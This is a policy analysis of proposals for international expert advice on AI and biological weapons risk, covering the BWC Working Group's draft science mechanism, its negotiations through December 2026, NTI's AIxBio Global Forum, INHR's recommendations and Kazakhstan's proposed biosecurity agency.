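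Scientific advisory boards are fairly common in international bodies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent organisation, the OPCW, with inspectors and a Scientific Advisory Board. The International Criminal Court and the UN Secretary-General also have scientific advisory boards, according to *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (2023), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

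BWC members tried to strengthen the treaty in the 1990s by negotiating a legally binding protocol. The talks stopped in 2001, after the United States said it could not agree to any outcome. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) points out that the negotiators worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to end the talks. Several delegations had wanted to continue.

That left the treaty's Review Conferences, held every five years, at which governments must take new scientific developments into account. Between conferences, members rely on a small office called the Implementation Support Unit. The science can change considerably in five years. The last conference opened in November 2022, the same week OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next is due in 2027.

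The 2022 Review Conference created a Working Group, open to all member states, to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. The conference gave the group seven topics, including verification, and 15 meeting days a year until the end of 2026. It also asked the group to recommend how to set up two mechanisms, one to provide scientific advice and the other to help countries cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. Only a Review Conference, or a special conference that members call for the purpose, can create the mechanisms.

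### The proposed science mechanism

The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, which the group's chair circulated on 1 October 2025, describes a three-part mechanism. Negotiators have since changed some details but kept the structure.

| Part | Members | Meetings | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member state that nominates one | Four days a year | A broad review of the year's topics |
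| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Two meetings of three days a year | Findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | As needed | A report on one narrow question |

Every country has a seat on the Review Group. The group passes its review to the Reporting Committee, which studies the same topics in more depth. Six days of formal meetings a year is very little for that job, although the draft allows extra meetings online. The UN panel met far more often before its first report.

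Governments nominate the members of the Review Group directly, and the Review Conference appoints the Reporting Committee from government nominees. By contrast, anyone could apply to join the UN panel. Members of the Review Group and Reporting Committee would serve in a personal capacity, as the UN panel's members do, but a virologist whose government disliked her views would have little chance of a seat.

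In February 2026, delegations became more supportive of a two-stage procedure in which the mechanism's chair would draw up a list of experts, in consultation with governments, and the Review Conference would adopt the whole list at once. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that the chair would have to start work before the conference, but the mechanism wouldn't exist until the conference created it. A one-off arrangement for the first round would solve this problem.

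The draft lists universities, research institutes, biology companies, and defence and military organisations as sources of members. It doesn't list AI companies, and it gives preference to people who already know how the treaty works. The committee would therefore probably have many members who could judge whether a viral sequence is dangerous and few who could judge whether removing it from the training data had worked, which is the reverse of the UN panel's problem. A temporary working group could fix this for a particular question, because its members can come from outside the mechanism and its chair can invite further specialists from industry.

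All members must be citizens of states that have joined the treaty. Israel has neither signed nor joined it (draft report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025), so an Israeli AI researcher with no other nationality could not take part. The draft extends the rule to observers. In February, Australia questioned whether the BWC should restrict the nationality of the WHO's representative.

The mechanism's remit suits the subject well. It covers developments that could pose a significant risk of use for banned purposes, those that could strengthen the treaty, and ways of governing science. The draft doesn't need to single out AI, and doesn't, because the treaty defines a weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of agents or techniques. The mechanism could assess whether a set of viral data would help a well-equipped state laboratory, a question the UN panel cannot address. Defence scientists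 could help to answer it, though they may also be the least free to share what they know.

The mechanism could also make recommendations, which the UN panel is not allowed to do. These would be non-binding and addressed to governments, not AI developers. But a recommendation that governments keep certain data out of publicly available models would be much closer to a hazard definition than anything the UN panel can write.

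#### The chemical weapons model

The Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, based parts of his proposal on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). That board also has 25 members who serve in a personal capacity and uses temporary working groups.

The OPCW, however, has a director-general, who appoints the board's members and receives its advice. Governments can nominate people and argue about the advice later, but they don't have to agree on every appointment. The BWC has no such official. If it copied the board, its member states would have to choose the experts, set their topics and receive their reports collectively, and they take decisions by consensus.

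#### How fast it could report

Some governments wanted the mechanism to report every year, while others wanted only the five-yearly Review Conference to consider its reports. In August 2026 they compromised. The Review Group will report to member states every year, and the Review Conference will get a compilation of the five years' work. Annual reporting is important for AI because a finding held until a Review Conference could be about a model that nobody has used for years.

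Even so, the mechanism would be slow. Under the October 2025 draft, governments could assign a topic at their annual meeting in December but would not see the results until the following December. The Review Group would meet by about mid-March, and the Reporting Committee would meet twice during the year.

Temporary working groups are meant for more urgent questions. But under the draft, each group must be approved through a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a government objects by a deadline, and its list of members must then be approved the same way. Negotiators agreed in February that a new group should have 60 days' notice of its first meeting, unless its members accept less. That notice period alone is about as long as the UN panel took to complete its first brief.

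#### Money and independence

Under the draft, the mechanism would have three full-time staff, and the treaty's regular budget would pay for the Reporting Committee's members. This arrangement would be more secure than the UN panel's mix of borrowed staff and donations, provided governments pay. CBW Events' report on the sixth session estimates that the first phase of the whole strengthening package, of which science advice is only one part, would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget. Many governments have a policy of zero growth in their payments to international bodies.

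Experts would have to declare conflicts of interest. In August some delegates asked what would happen to an expert who didn't, and whether the government that nominated them would be at fault, but nobody had an answer. CBW Events is less worried, because an expert who conceals an interest risks losing future appointments and funding. That argument is reasonable for academics but seems weaker for an expert who works for the ministry that wanted the interest concealed.

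### Two meanings of consensus

Scientists usually say there is a consensus when nearly everyone who has studied a question properly agrees on the answer. Diplomats have a consensus only when no delegation objects to a text. Meyer has described diplomatic consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with.

Experts can reach a scientific consensus without a diplomatic one, or the reverse. If 24 of the 25 experts on the Reporting Committee concluded that AI models now help trained biologists to fix failed experiments, that would be a scientific consensus, but the last expert's objection would prevent a diplomatic one. All 25 might instead accept a sentence saying that AI "may present both opportunities and challenges", which would be a diplomatic consensus but would give an AI developer no useful information.

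Under the October 2025 draft, the experts would adopt their reports "by consensus, including different and any minority views". On a generous reading, a dissenter has no reason to block a report because it will include the dissent. On a stricter reading, the report still needs everyone's approval, so a dissenter can withhold it until the majority's finding appears as just one opinion among several. The Working Group discussed the meaning of "consensus" in August 2025 but did not settle it. A year later, Meyer set the question aside so that other work could continue.

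Several delegates who wanted consensus reports said in February 2026 that they could accept what CBW Events calls a "some say this, some say that" report. Such a report might be more useful to a developer than one that leaves out the disagreement, provided it gives the number of experts on each side and their reasons. If it only lists the views, a developer can't tell whether an objection comes from one expert at a government laboratory or from half the field.

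The UN panel's rule, which records a member's dissent but doesn't let it stop publication, is better here. The BWC's negotiators could adopt the same rule for the experts and keep diplomatic consensus for governments' own decisions. Some of them, including Meyer, have acknowledged that scientific and political judgements are different. In July 2025, the International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* argued for an independent body that stays scientifically grounded and can bring in extra expertise when needed.

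Changing the rule for reports wouldn't remove the veto, however, because the draft also requires consensus at an earlier stage, when the Review Conference chooses the mechanism's broad themes. A government that didn't want a finding about AI could avoid the argument over evidence by keeping AI off the list of themes. In February, a number of delegations asked to delete the words "by consensus" from the paragraph on themes, and others insisted on keeping them.

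If a Review Conference has to renew the mechanism by consensus, one government could also end it by withholding its agreement. Delegations disagreed in February over whether the mechanism should continue until a Review Conference closes it or need a fresh decision every five years. In August, Meyer read out a paragraph under which the conference would "decide on the renewal of its mandate", according to a United Nations transcript.

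Part of the problem is inexperience. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advice works. But diplomats change posts every few years, and by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those present had received this training. CBW Events thinks that many of the others imagine a simple process in which officials ask a question and experts answer it. In practice, the way officials phrase the question can shape the answer, and the experts may know that it's the wrong question. For instance, an official might ask which pathogens AI models can describe when the more important issue is which laboratory problems they can solve.

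In February 2024, scientists held a simulated advisory meeting on AI in Trieste, Italy. They did not attempt recommendations, so the exercise is poor evidence about the step where the two kinds of consensus are most likely to conflict, since it is much easier to agree on what AI can do in biology than on what governments should do about it.

### The negotiations so far

The 2022 conference encouraged the Working Group to finish before the end of 2025 if it could. It missed that date.

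| Session | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 2–13 December 2024 | Russia stops a plan for a special conference to adopt both mechanisms early |
| Sixth | 11–22 August 2025 | Discussion of a combined draft; no agreement on what consensus means |
| Seventh | 8–12 December 2025 | About half the text agreed; closes without a final report |
| Eighth | 9–13 February 2026 | About 75% of the text agreed, formally or informally |
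| Ninth | 17–21 August 2026 | 93.5% agreed, formally or informally |
| Tenth | 7–11 December 2026 | Last session under the 2022 mandate |

These percentages may overstate how close the talks are to success. They are based on the number of words agreed, and the words still in dispute are the ones governments care about most. The agreement is also provisional, since no government is bound by any paragraph unless the whole report is adopted. On the first day of the August session, delegations publicly refused to confirm several paragraphs they had accepted in private. Meyer asked them what the point was of sending diplomats to informal consultations, and ended the meeting early so they could think about whether they wanted to be serious.

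The session improved after that. Small groups took over the hardest subjects, and Pakistan led the one on science. That group settled the reporting schedule, how long temporary working groups can last, what the Review Group may discuss, and how to replace a committee member who leaves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, also identifies the science mechanism as an area of measurable progress.

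The science mechanism might well exist by now if governments had negotiated it separately. CBW Events reported in 2024 that delegations already regarded it as more mature than the cooperation mechanism. But the two have become politically linked, so disputes over trade are delaying the science mechanism too. In August 2025, CBW Events judged that neither was likely to pass without the other.

### Who objects to what

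The trade dispute is about exports of biological materials and technology. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell, and they want the report to address sanctions, which the negotiators call "unilateral coercive measures". Exporting countries want to keep the sovereign right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. Governments have held these positions for decades. In August, India and Norway led a small group on the dispute. It agreed on one paragraph by recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said, but did not agree on all of the text.

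CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected to the general direction of the draft. Iran wants equal treatment for all seven topics in the mandate, and in December 2025 it repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported. It had already used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences. Russia's objections have been more about procedure. In February 2026, three years into the process, it suggested that the Working Group was only on a "first reading" of the text, and Meyer firmly rejected this. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries met and promised to cooperate more fully on the BWC, among other subjects.

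Under the October 2025 draft, the annual Meeting of States Parties would assign the science mechanism's topics, appoint its chair and manage its budget. One of Russia's procedural objections, about how observers take part in that meeting, has prevented governments from adopting the meeting's rules. From the 2022 Review Conference until at least December 2025, the meeting did little more than approve dates for the following year. Some governments want to give it real powers over the mechanism, while others want to reserve these for the Review Conference. Relying on the annual meeting could easily leave the mechanism without a topic or a chair, while relying on the Review Conference would mean it could get new instructions only every five years.

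The United States supports much of the package but has been alone on several points. In August it was the only delegation that would not accept wording on geographical and gender balance among the experts. Niger wanted the text to require equitable geographical representation, not just give it due regard, and many delegations agreed. The dispute has some bearing on AI, because strict regional balance on a committee of only 25 would limit the number of experts from the United States and China, which lead in the field. But a committee drawn largely from those two countries would have trouble persuading others.

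The United States also opposed letting donors other than member states pay into the fund for cooperation. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union couldn't. The United States also wanted to delete a sentence about the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary model for scientists' codes of conduct. China had earlier wanted governments to "endorse" the guidelines and said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Any of these disputes could stop the report, though none is about whether the BWC should have scientific advice.

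### The American plan for AI verification

In September 2025, US President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He didn't explain how the system would work.

Verification is the BWC's oldest problem. Much of the equipment for making a biological weapon is also used to make vaccines, so finding it in a laboratory proves little. An AI system might help by comparing a country's declarations with its publications and purchases and flagging discrepancies. But someone would still have to visit the laboratory, and a government under suspicion would question who trained the system and on what data. Russia and China would immediately raise this objection to an American system.

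CBW Events' daily accounts of the February and August 2026 negotiating sessions describe several American statements on verification but no proposal for the planned AI system, although the small groups met in private. In February, the United States asked to confine future talks on verification to the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted, some because they also want verification to cover the treaty's promises of peaceful cooperation. In August, the United States raised questions about whether any measures should be legally binding.

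Governments broadly agree that the 2027 Review Conference should set up a new working group on compliance and verification, with a proposed 20 meeting days a year. The group could examine in detail an AI system offered by a country. The science mechanism would help, because someone independent of that country would have to assess whether the system worked.

### The December 2026 session

The tenth session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's official page, *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. Guterres opened it with a video message. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he warned that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power more accessible and faster to unleash, and that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it". He urged delegates to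 agree on their report that week and to give the new mechanisms the people and resources they need.

This was a much more direct warning about AI and biological weapons than governments heard at the Global Dialogue. Meyer had made a similar point in August, citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Delegates in Geneva already seem to accept that AI matters. They disagree about sanctions, donors and vetoes, and a stronger warning about AI does little to resolve those disagreements.

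If the Working Group adopts its report, the 2027 Review Conference can create the science mechanism, and the first annual report might follow in 2028. Meyer has warned that this depends on the drafting. Unless governments find a way for the decisions to take effect immediately, the conference might only start a process that has to wait for the next one, in 2032.

If the group fails, its mandate runs out. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that the whole process could implode and send them back to where they were in 2021. Many governments would be reluctant to pay for another four years of talks. Individual delegates have begun to consider moving some of the work to another treaty, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientific advice could support investigations of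 alleged attacks under the protocol, which makes no promises about trade or cooperation for governments to bargain over. But advice on investigating an attack would come too late to help an AI developer decide what to leave out of a model.

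## Proposals for a standing body on AI and biology

Nobody appears to have published a full design for a standing international expert body devoted solely to AI and biological risk. Such a design would specify who picks the experts, who pays them, how they agree on a text, and who has to respond to it. So far there is a working forum, a list of recommendations, and a draft treaty for a much larger biological agency.

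The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) began convening the AIxBio Global Forum in 2024. ("AIxBio" means the overlap between AI and the life sciences.) NTI set out its plan for the Forum in a design paper that year, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*. INHR, an organisation in Geneva and the United States that brings Chinese, American and other experts together to discuss AI, published *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* in 2025. Kazakhstan submitted a draft treaty, *Possible elements of a Draft Statute* (2024), to the Working Group of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

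| | AIxBio Global Forum | INHR recommendations | Kazakhstan's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a shared view of the risks, guide research, spread good practice | Advise governments, including on exploring new institutions | Verify the BWC, help countries cooperate, host scientific advice |
| Members | More than 25 experts and industry leaders | 14 organisations that endorsed the text | BWC states that join the statute |
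| Legal basis | None | None | A new treaty |
| Funding | NTI runs it; foundations or governments may pay later | Support from Founders Pledge, a charity | Members' dues on the UN scale, plus donations |
| Powers | Publishes voluntary guidance | None | Verification, once states agree on the rules |
| Status | Active | Published in December 2025 | No treaty after six years |

### The AIxBio Global Forum

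The Forum has much of the biological expertise that the UN panel lacks. Its web page, NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, lists 19 members, about half of whom work for organisations that deal with pathogens, vaccines or biosecurity. Weiwen Zhang, for example, comes from a biosafety research centre at Tianjin University, and James Diggans from Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind is the only listed member from a leading AI developer, though some members chose not to be listed.

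Before deciding how the Forum should work, NTI compared seven existing organisations. It described only the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, as a producer of technical standards, and gave slowness as its drawback. ICAO has 193 member countries and takes about two years to write a standard. For the short term, NTI preferred to copy two private organisations, the World Economic Forum and IBBIS, a foundation that develops biosecurity tools with industry. NTI noted that IBBIS may have limited reach because it has no official ties to the UN, a weakness that NTI's Forum shares.

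In the longer term, the Forum could become part of a UN agency, stay independent, or join the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with companies and charities as members. NTI thought governments were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI, so it leaned towards keeping the Forum independent, with support from a growing group of willing countries. It hoped the Forum would have its own staff and be separate from NTI within two to three years, by 2026 or 2027. In August 2026, NTI was still convening the Forum's newest working group.

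The Forum's first two working groups, on biological design tools and on tracking new risks, drew more than 50 experts to their opening meetings, according to NTI's *Risky Business* blog. In 2026 the Forum published two surveys of new AI capabilities in biology, the first in March and the second covering the spring. At that rate, it can identify new capabilities well before an annual report would cover them.

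It also organised a public statement in 2025, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which now has 43 signatories, including the Harvard geneticist George Church, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and an Anthropic employee. The signatories warned that within the next few years, without sufficient safeguards, an attacker might be able to use AI to design a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. They called for "governance mechanisms" but did not ask for a new institution.

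Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, also signed the statement. In July 2026 the panel described the extent of the risk as poorly understood. That is compatible with the statement, which calls the timeline uncertain, and Bengio evidently doesn't see uncertainty as a reason to wait.

#### The evaluation group

The Forum's newest group does work that a dedicated body would also have to do. Its members test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026). NTI convenes the group with Concordia AI, an organisation in China and Singapore, and SecureBio gives technical advice.

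Two teams can test the same model and get different results for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, one team might set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", without either reporting the setting. A government that reads both results could easily conclude that one team is incompetent or that the developer has quietly changed the model.

The group plans to write a shared template for reporting results, a common set of terms and a research agenda. It will also give its participants the same test result and ask what each would do about safeguards and release. The exercise should show whether they disagree about the evidence, about who the attacker is likely to be, or about how much risk to accept. Defining a hazard requires agreement on all three, and only the first is purely scientific.

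The group won't test or certify models, audit companies or decide whether anyone should release a model. Participants may discuss only public information, and only in general terms. This rule lets Chinese and American evaluators meet without passing on anything secret or dangerous. But evaluators keep many of their best questions private so that developers can't train models on them and attackers can't learn from them. If two evaluators disagree because of their private questions, the group can recommend a further study but can't look at the questions.

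### The call for an official forum

In February 2025, 14 senior leaders and experts took part in an exercise run by NTI at the Munich Security Conference. In the fictional scenario, an extremist group used biological AI models to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) report in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that the participants saw a need for an "official forum" to assess and address such risks. The forum would analyse threats, forecast the most worrying scenarios and discuss red lines, meaning levels of capability that should trigger immediate action.

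The participants had little interest in an entirely new regime, however, and thought that the BWC and the WHO lacked the technical expertise and flexibility for the job. They therefore wanted something official that was neither a new treaty nor a burden on the existing ones. Severance and colleagues don't explain what would make it official. In their own recommendations, they propose a "global platform" and say the AIxBio Global Forum deserves more international support.

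NTI unsurprisingly recommends its own project, and the Forum may well be the best candidate. But more support wouldn't give it a mandate from governments. A group of governments could give it a modest mandate fairly easily, without a treaty, by formally asking for its advice and promising to publish a reply.

The exercise is also a warning that experts might decide against some safeguards. Of the safeguards they discussed, participants were least enthusiastic about controlling the data used to train biological AI models. They thought this would be hard because so much biological data is already public, and most wanted to reject the idea or explore it only in very limited contexts. They preferred managed access, in which people have to show who they are and why they need a powerful tool.

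This is weak evidence about which safeguards work, because only 14 people took part and they hardly discussed private data or data that doesn't exist yet. It also fits poorly with what developers do, since the teams behind Evo 2 and ESM3-open both left viral data out of training. A dedicated body shouldn't assume that biosecurity experts will want to list data to exclude. They might prefer to define which users should access which capabilities.

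#### Who pays for the experts

Private money supports much of this work. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, paid for the Munich exercise, and Founders Pledge supported the dialogue behind INHR's recommendations. A funder can influence research by choosing which questions to fund, even if it doesn't dictate the conclusions. For example, a foundation that worries mainly about engineered pandemics might fund many studies of how AI could help a terrorist but none of how overly restrictive models hinder vaccine researchers.

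NTI acknowledges the danger, and its design paper recommends that the Forum publish its finances, include industry and the public sector in its governance, and protect itself from undue influence by any one organisation or government. These measures are sensible, but governments would probably also want a limit on the share of its funding that one donor may provide.

The evaluation group doesn't publish its membership list, so outsiders can't check who takes part or what interests they have. The usual argument for secrecy, that people speak more freely, justifies keeping remarks anonymous, as the group's rules already do. It's a weaker reason for withholding the list, especially as most of the Forum's own members have let NTI print their names.

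### INHR's recommendations

INHR's list has 14 endorsers, some of which would rarely sign the same document. They include St Petersburg State University in Russia, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Council on Strategic Risks in the United States, the United Services Institution of India, and a trade and development centre with offices in Guinea and Switzerland. The dialogue that led to the list was originally about the safety of military AI, but added a working group on AI and biology in May 2024. The group met in Thailand, the United States, Geneva and Shanghai.

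INHR makes 20 recommendations, and the first 16 are mostly about what governments should do at home, such as testing models and requiring companies to screen DNA orders. The last four are international:

- Consider a mechanism to give BWC members scientific support on the risks of AI and other new technologies.
- Hold dialogues to "investigate" international agreements, institutions or other measures against the gravest risks.
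- Name one national institution as the technical contact for other governments.
- Share information about threats, in support of counter-terrorism.

None of these is a design for a dedicated body. "Investigate" is a cautious word, and it may have been about as far as organisations from China, Russia and the United States could go together. Their task was also easier than a diplomat's, because their signatures didn't bind any government. Still, they agreed on a fairly detailed text about AI and biology, including that governments should consider limiting access to some models trained on sensitive biological data. This suggests that the biology isn't the main obstacle to an international agreement.

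The third recommendation may be the most useful. A government can name a contact point on its own, so no other country can block it. Twenty contacts who know and trust each other could compare definitions of hazard long before any treaty came into force.

At least six of the 14 organisations that endorsed INHR's proposal have someone who belongs to the Forum or signed its 2025 statement: Concordia AI, IBBIS, Sentinel Bio, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the United Services Institution of India. Agreement between the Forum and INHR's endorsers is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it looks. The overlap also shows how few people work on this subject, and a new body would have to recruit many of them.

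### Kazakhstan's biological security agency

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety in September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an early paper, Kazakhstan described it as a specialised agency accountable to the UN Security Council. Some members of the Biological Weapons Convention wanted control to stay with the member states, and Kazakhstan changed its plan accordingly.

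It also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name. The Trench's *Biological weapons* (2025), from a blog that follows the treaty, explains that Kazakh and Russian each have one word for both biosafety and biosecurity. The original proposal therefore probably covered deliberate misuse too, though the new name ties the agency more closely to the BWC.

The agency Kazakhstan proposes would look much like the OPCW, the organisation for chemical weapons. All members would meet at a yearly conference, a smaller executive council would supervise the agency between meetings, and a director-general would run its staff. The agency would verify that states obey the BWC, but only after they had agreed on separate rules for verification. Until then, its staff would prepare for that work. The conference would decide important matters by consensus "as far as possible", but Kazakhstan doesn't specify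 what happens if members can't reach consensus.

Kazakhstan's *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024) mentions AI once, in a list that also includes gene editing. The statute covers AI only indirectly, by having the agency host the BWC science mechanism. Kazakhstan leaves the mechanism's membership and remit to the existing negotiations, so the agency wouldn't bring in more AI experts than the mechanism would have without it. The agency would mainly add permanent staff and a director-general, which the BWC lacks.

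#### Large and small countries

Small countries often worry that the leading AI states would dominate a new body. Kazakhstan's draft has an unusually strong protection against this. A country would serve on the executive council for two years and then couldn't return for ten years, so China and the United States would be absent most of the time.

ICAO does nearly the opposite, since its council includes states of "chief importance" to air transport. NTI suggests that a similar rule for AI could combine broad membership with the experience of the countries that develop the most models. ICAO's approach seems better for this subject, despite the risk that those countries would dominate the council. A council without China or the United States would oversee advice about models that come almost entirely from those two countries, and neither would have much reason to act on it. The other members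 could limit the risk of domination by giving the council control of the budget and the programme but not of the experts' findings.

#### The cost

Members would pay in proportion to their UN dues and could also make donations. Kazakhstan argues that a single agency would save money by putting several planned mechanisms under one management. That is plausible for mechanisms that governments intend to create anyway. But verification would be an additional task that requires training inspectors and visiting laboratories, and the concept paper does not estimate the total cost.

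Governments have been reluctant to spend even small amounts on the BWC. They limited the Working Group to three weeks of meetings a year partly because they were short of money and staff, according to a United Nations (2025) document. They are therefore unlikely to finance a new agency soon. A small dedicated body would cost much less because it would have no inspectors and might need only a few dozen part-time experts and a small office.

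#### Six years of talks

In November 2024, a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution that encouraged the Working Group to consider the "possibility" of an agency. The resolution only encourages discussion, so The Trench's conclusion that all states had accepted the need for an international organisation seems too strong. The European Union immediately called it premature to endorse a single solution, and Switzerland and Singapore wanted the Working Group to decide. The United States said it envisioned a self-governing organisation to support the BWC, a friendlier response than its later vote against the UN panel's members.

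The Working Group has since concentrated on separate mechanisms for scientific advice and for cooperation. The Trench expects this step-by-step approach to last beyond the 2027 Review Conference, and most likely beyond the one in 2032. Kazakhstan is still seeking support for the agency, which it discussed with Russian officials in May 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and Russia Hold Interagency Consultations on Biological Security* (2026). In November its foreign minister, Mukhtar Tleuberdi, asked partners at a security forum in Moscow to help create the agency, according to *Казахстан выступил за создание международного агентства по биобезопасности* (2026) by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Russian support would help in talks that Russia has often held up, but it could also make some Western governments more suspicious.

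The Trench suggests that Kazakhstan could use the waiting time to invite scientists and other experts to draft blueprints for parts of the agency, and circulate them as technical reports that no government has to accept or reject. Canada did something similar in 1987, during the chemical weapons negotiations, when it produced a study of how an international verification organisation might work. A blueprint for a small AI unit would be a good place to start, because the existing drafts contain little about AI.

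### An IPCC for AI and biology

None of the three texts in the first table proposes a body modelled on the IPCC, though people often mention it when they discuss expert bodies on AI. NTI described how an agency similar to ICAO might work, but judged that governments probably wouldn't create one.

A more definite proposal is an Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks. Experts from around the world would report on what they agree on, what they dispute and what is still unknown about the dangers that could do the most harm worldwide. The panel has no treaty, budget or members. If it were created, it would have to divide its attention between AI-enabled biological attacks, nuclear war and other global catastrophes.

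Critics of this idea worry that copying the IPCC would make catastrophic risks as politically divisive as climate change. Many voters now resent international expert bodies, so a politician could win support by opposing whatever such a panel recommended. Supporters reply that the IPCC didn't cause the division over climate, and that even people who oppose climate policies often accept its basic findings. They add that IPBES, the similar body for biodiversity, has existed since 2012 without becoming politically divisive. The critics answer that few American voters care about biodiversity, so the example of IPBES doesn't show how they would react to a panel on catastrophic risks.

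The critics are probably right about IPBES, and their wider concern is supported by the American vote against the UN panel's members before the panel had published anything. But the objection applies to almost any international body, including one without government involvement. It is a better argument for having several sources of advice, some of them national, than for having no international one.

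Supporters of the catastrophic risk panel also concede that a report many governments must approve, such as the IPCC's, tends to be more cautious than one from a single country, such as the US National Climate Assessment. A cautious finding could still be valuable in biology, because a developer would find it hard to defend ignoring something nearly every government had accepted.

Proposals from 2026 haven't filled the gap. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures, published in August by the American research organisation RAND, to restrict access to dangerous information and materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. It doesn't mention a new international body among them. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".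 Someone who believes both might reasonably prefer measures that work within a year or two to an institution that takes ten years to work.

#### Would a new body duplicate existing ones?

The UN panel, the International AI Safety Report and NTI's Forum already review much of the same research, and the BWC science mechanism may soon do so too. Another review of the same virology benchmarks would add little. Specialists are also scarce, so drafting for a new body would take time from their work for the existing ones.

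However, none of these bodies works mainly on AI and biology under a mandate from governments. The UN panel has such a mandate but wrote only four sentences on biological misuse, while the Forum specializes in the subject without one. A dedicated body could avoid most of the duplication by leaving general reviews to the others and working only on questions they leave open, such as which definition of hazard best separates harmful requests from useful ones. Its founders would have to write that restriction into its remit, since expert bodies tend to expand.

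### Lighter options

Governments could get much of the benefit without creating anything new.

#### A biology group inside the UN panel

The easiest option would be for the UN panel to set up a working group or publish a brief on AI and biology, because its rules already allow both. The panel could invite members of NTI's Forum as advisers to fill much of the gap in its expertise, provided it published their interests. A working group would be better than a single brief because it could update its conclusions as models improved. Either would still be subject to the panel's limits on military subjects and recommendations.

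#### A joint group with the BWC or the WHO

A temporary working group under the BWC's planned science mechanism could work with the UN panel on AI and cover subjects that the panel's mandate excludes. But the mechanism won't exist before 2027, and the two bodies have different rules on dissent, membership and military subjects. It might be simpler for them to review the evidence together and publish separate conclusions.

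The WHO could begin sooner, because it already has staff who work on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. According to Kazakhstan's concept paper, the WHO also publishes guidance on biosecurity and can send inspection teams. The experts in Munich doubted that it had the technical skills to deal with AI-enabled threats, but the UN panel could provide those. The WHO's health mandate would help in one respect, because it would give the organization good reason to object if a definition of hazard hindered vaccine research.

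#### National institutes that share work

Severance and colleagues recommend that every country with an AI industry or significant investment in AI set up an institute for AI safety and security whose mission includes biosecurity. Ten countries and the European Union made initial commitments on such institutes at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The institutes would test the safeguards that companies propose and could draw on intelligence about real threats, which neither the Forum nor the UN panel has. Governments could use the institutes' conclusions to shape national guidelines, incentives and regulations.

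But most countries don't have such an institute, and those that do are mostly countries that already lead in AI. A participant in NTI's Forum said that a country needs years of investment to benefit from AI, whereas "the risks will come for free". If a few rich countries decided among themselves what counts as a biological hazard, the others would have the same complaint that Pakistan made in Geneva about safety standards in general. The institutes could partly address this complaint by publishing their methods and inviting scientists from other countries to join the tests, although they couldn't share the most sensitive results.

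### How the options compare

The scores below are judgements about each option's prospects as of December 2026. Speed includes the time needed both to set up the body and to write a report.

| Option | Expertise | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum | High: biosecurity specialists and people who test models | Low: private, with no mandate from governments | High: already at work |
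| ICAO-style UN agency | High: could hire specialists in both fields | High: open to every country | Low: needs a treaty, then about two years per standard |
| INHR's national contact points | Medium: depends on each government | Medium: official, but each represents one country | Medium: each can start alone, but many must join |
| Kazakhstan's agency | Medium: strong on weapons, little on AI | High: members would govern and pay for it | Low: no treaty after six years |
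| Panel on global catastrophic risks | Medium: many other subjects to cover | High: governments would take part | Low: only an idea so far |
| IPCC-style body on AI and biology | High: a single subject | High: governments would approve the summary | Low: no design, and approval takes time |
| Biology group in the UN panel | Medium: strong on AI, would borrow biologists | Medium: UN mandate, but American opposition | High: about nine weeks for the first brief |
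| UN panel with the BWC or WHO | High: each could fill the other's gaps | Medium: two mandates, but no joint one | Medium: the WHO could start soon, the BWC couldn't |
| National institutes | High: can test models directly | Low: a few countries would decide for the rest | High: several institutes already exist |

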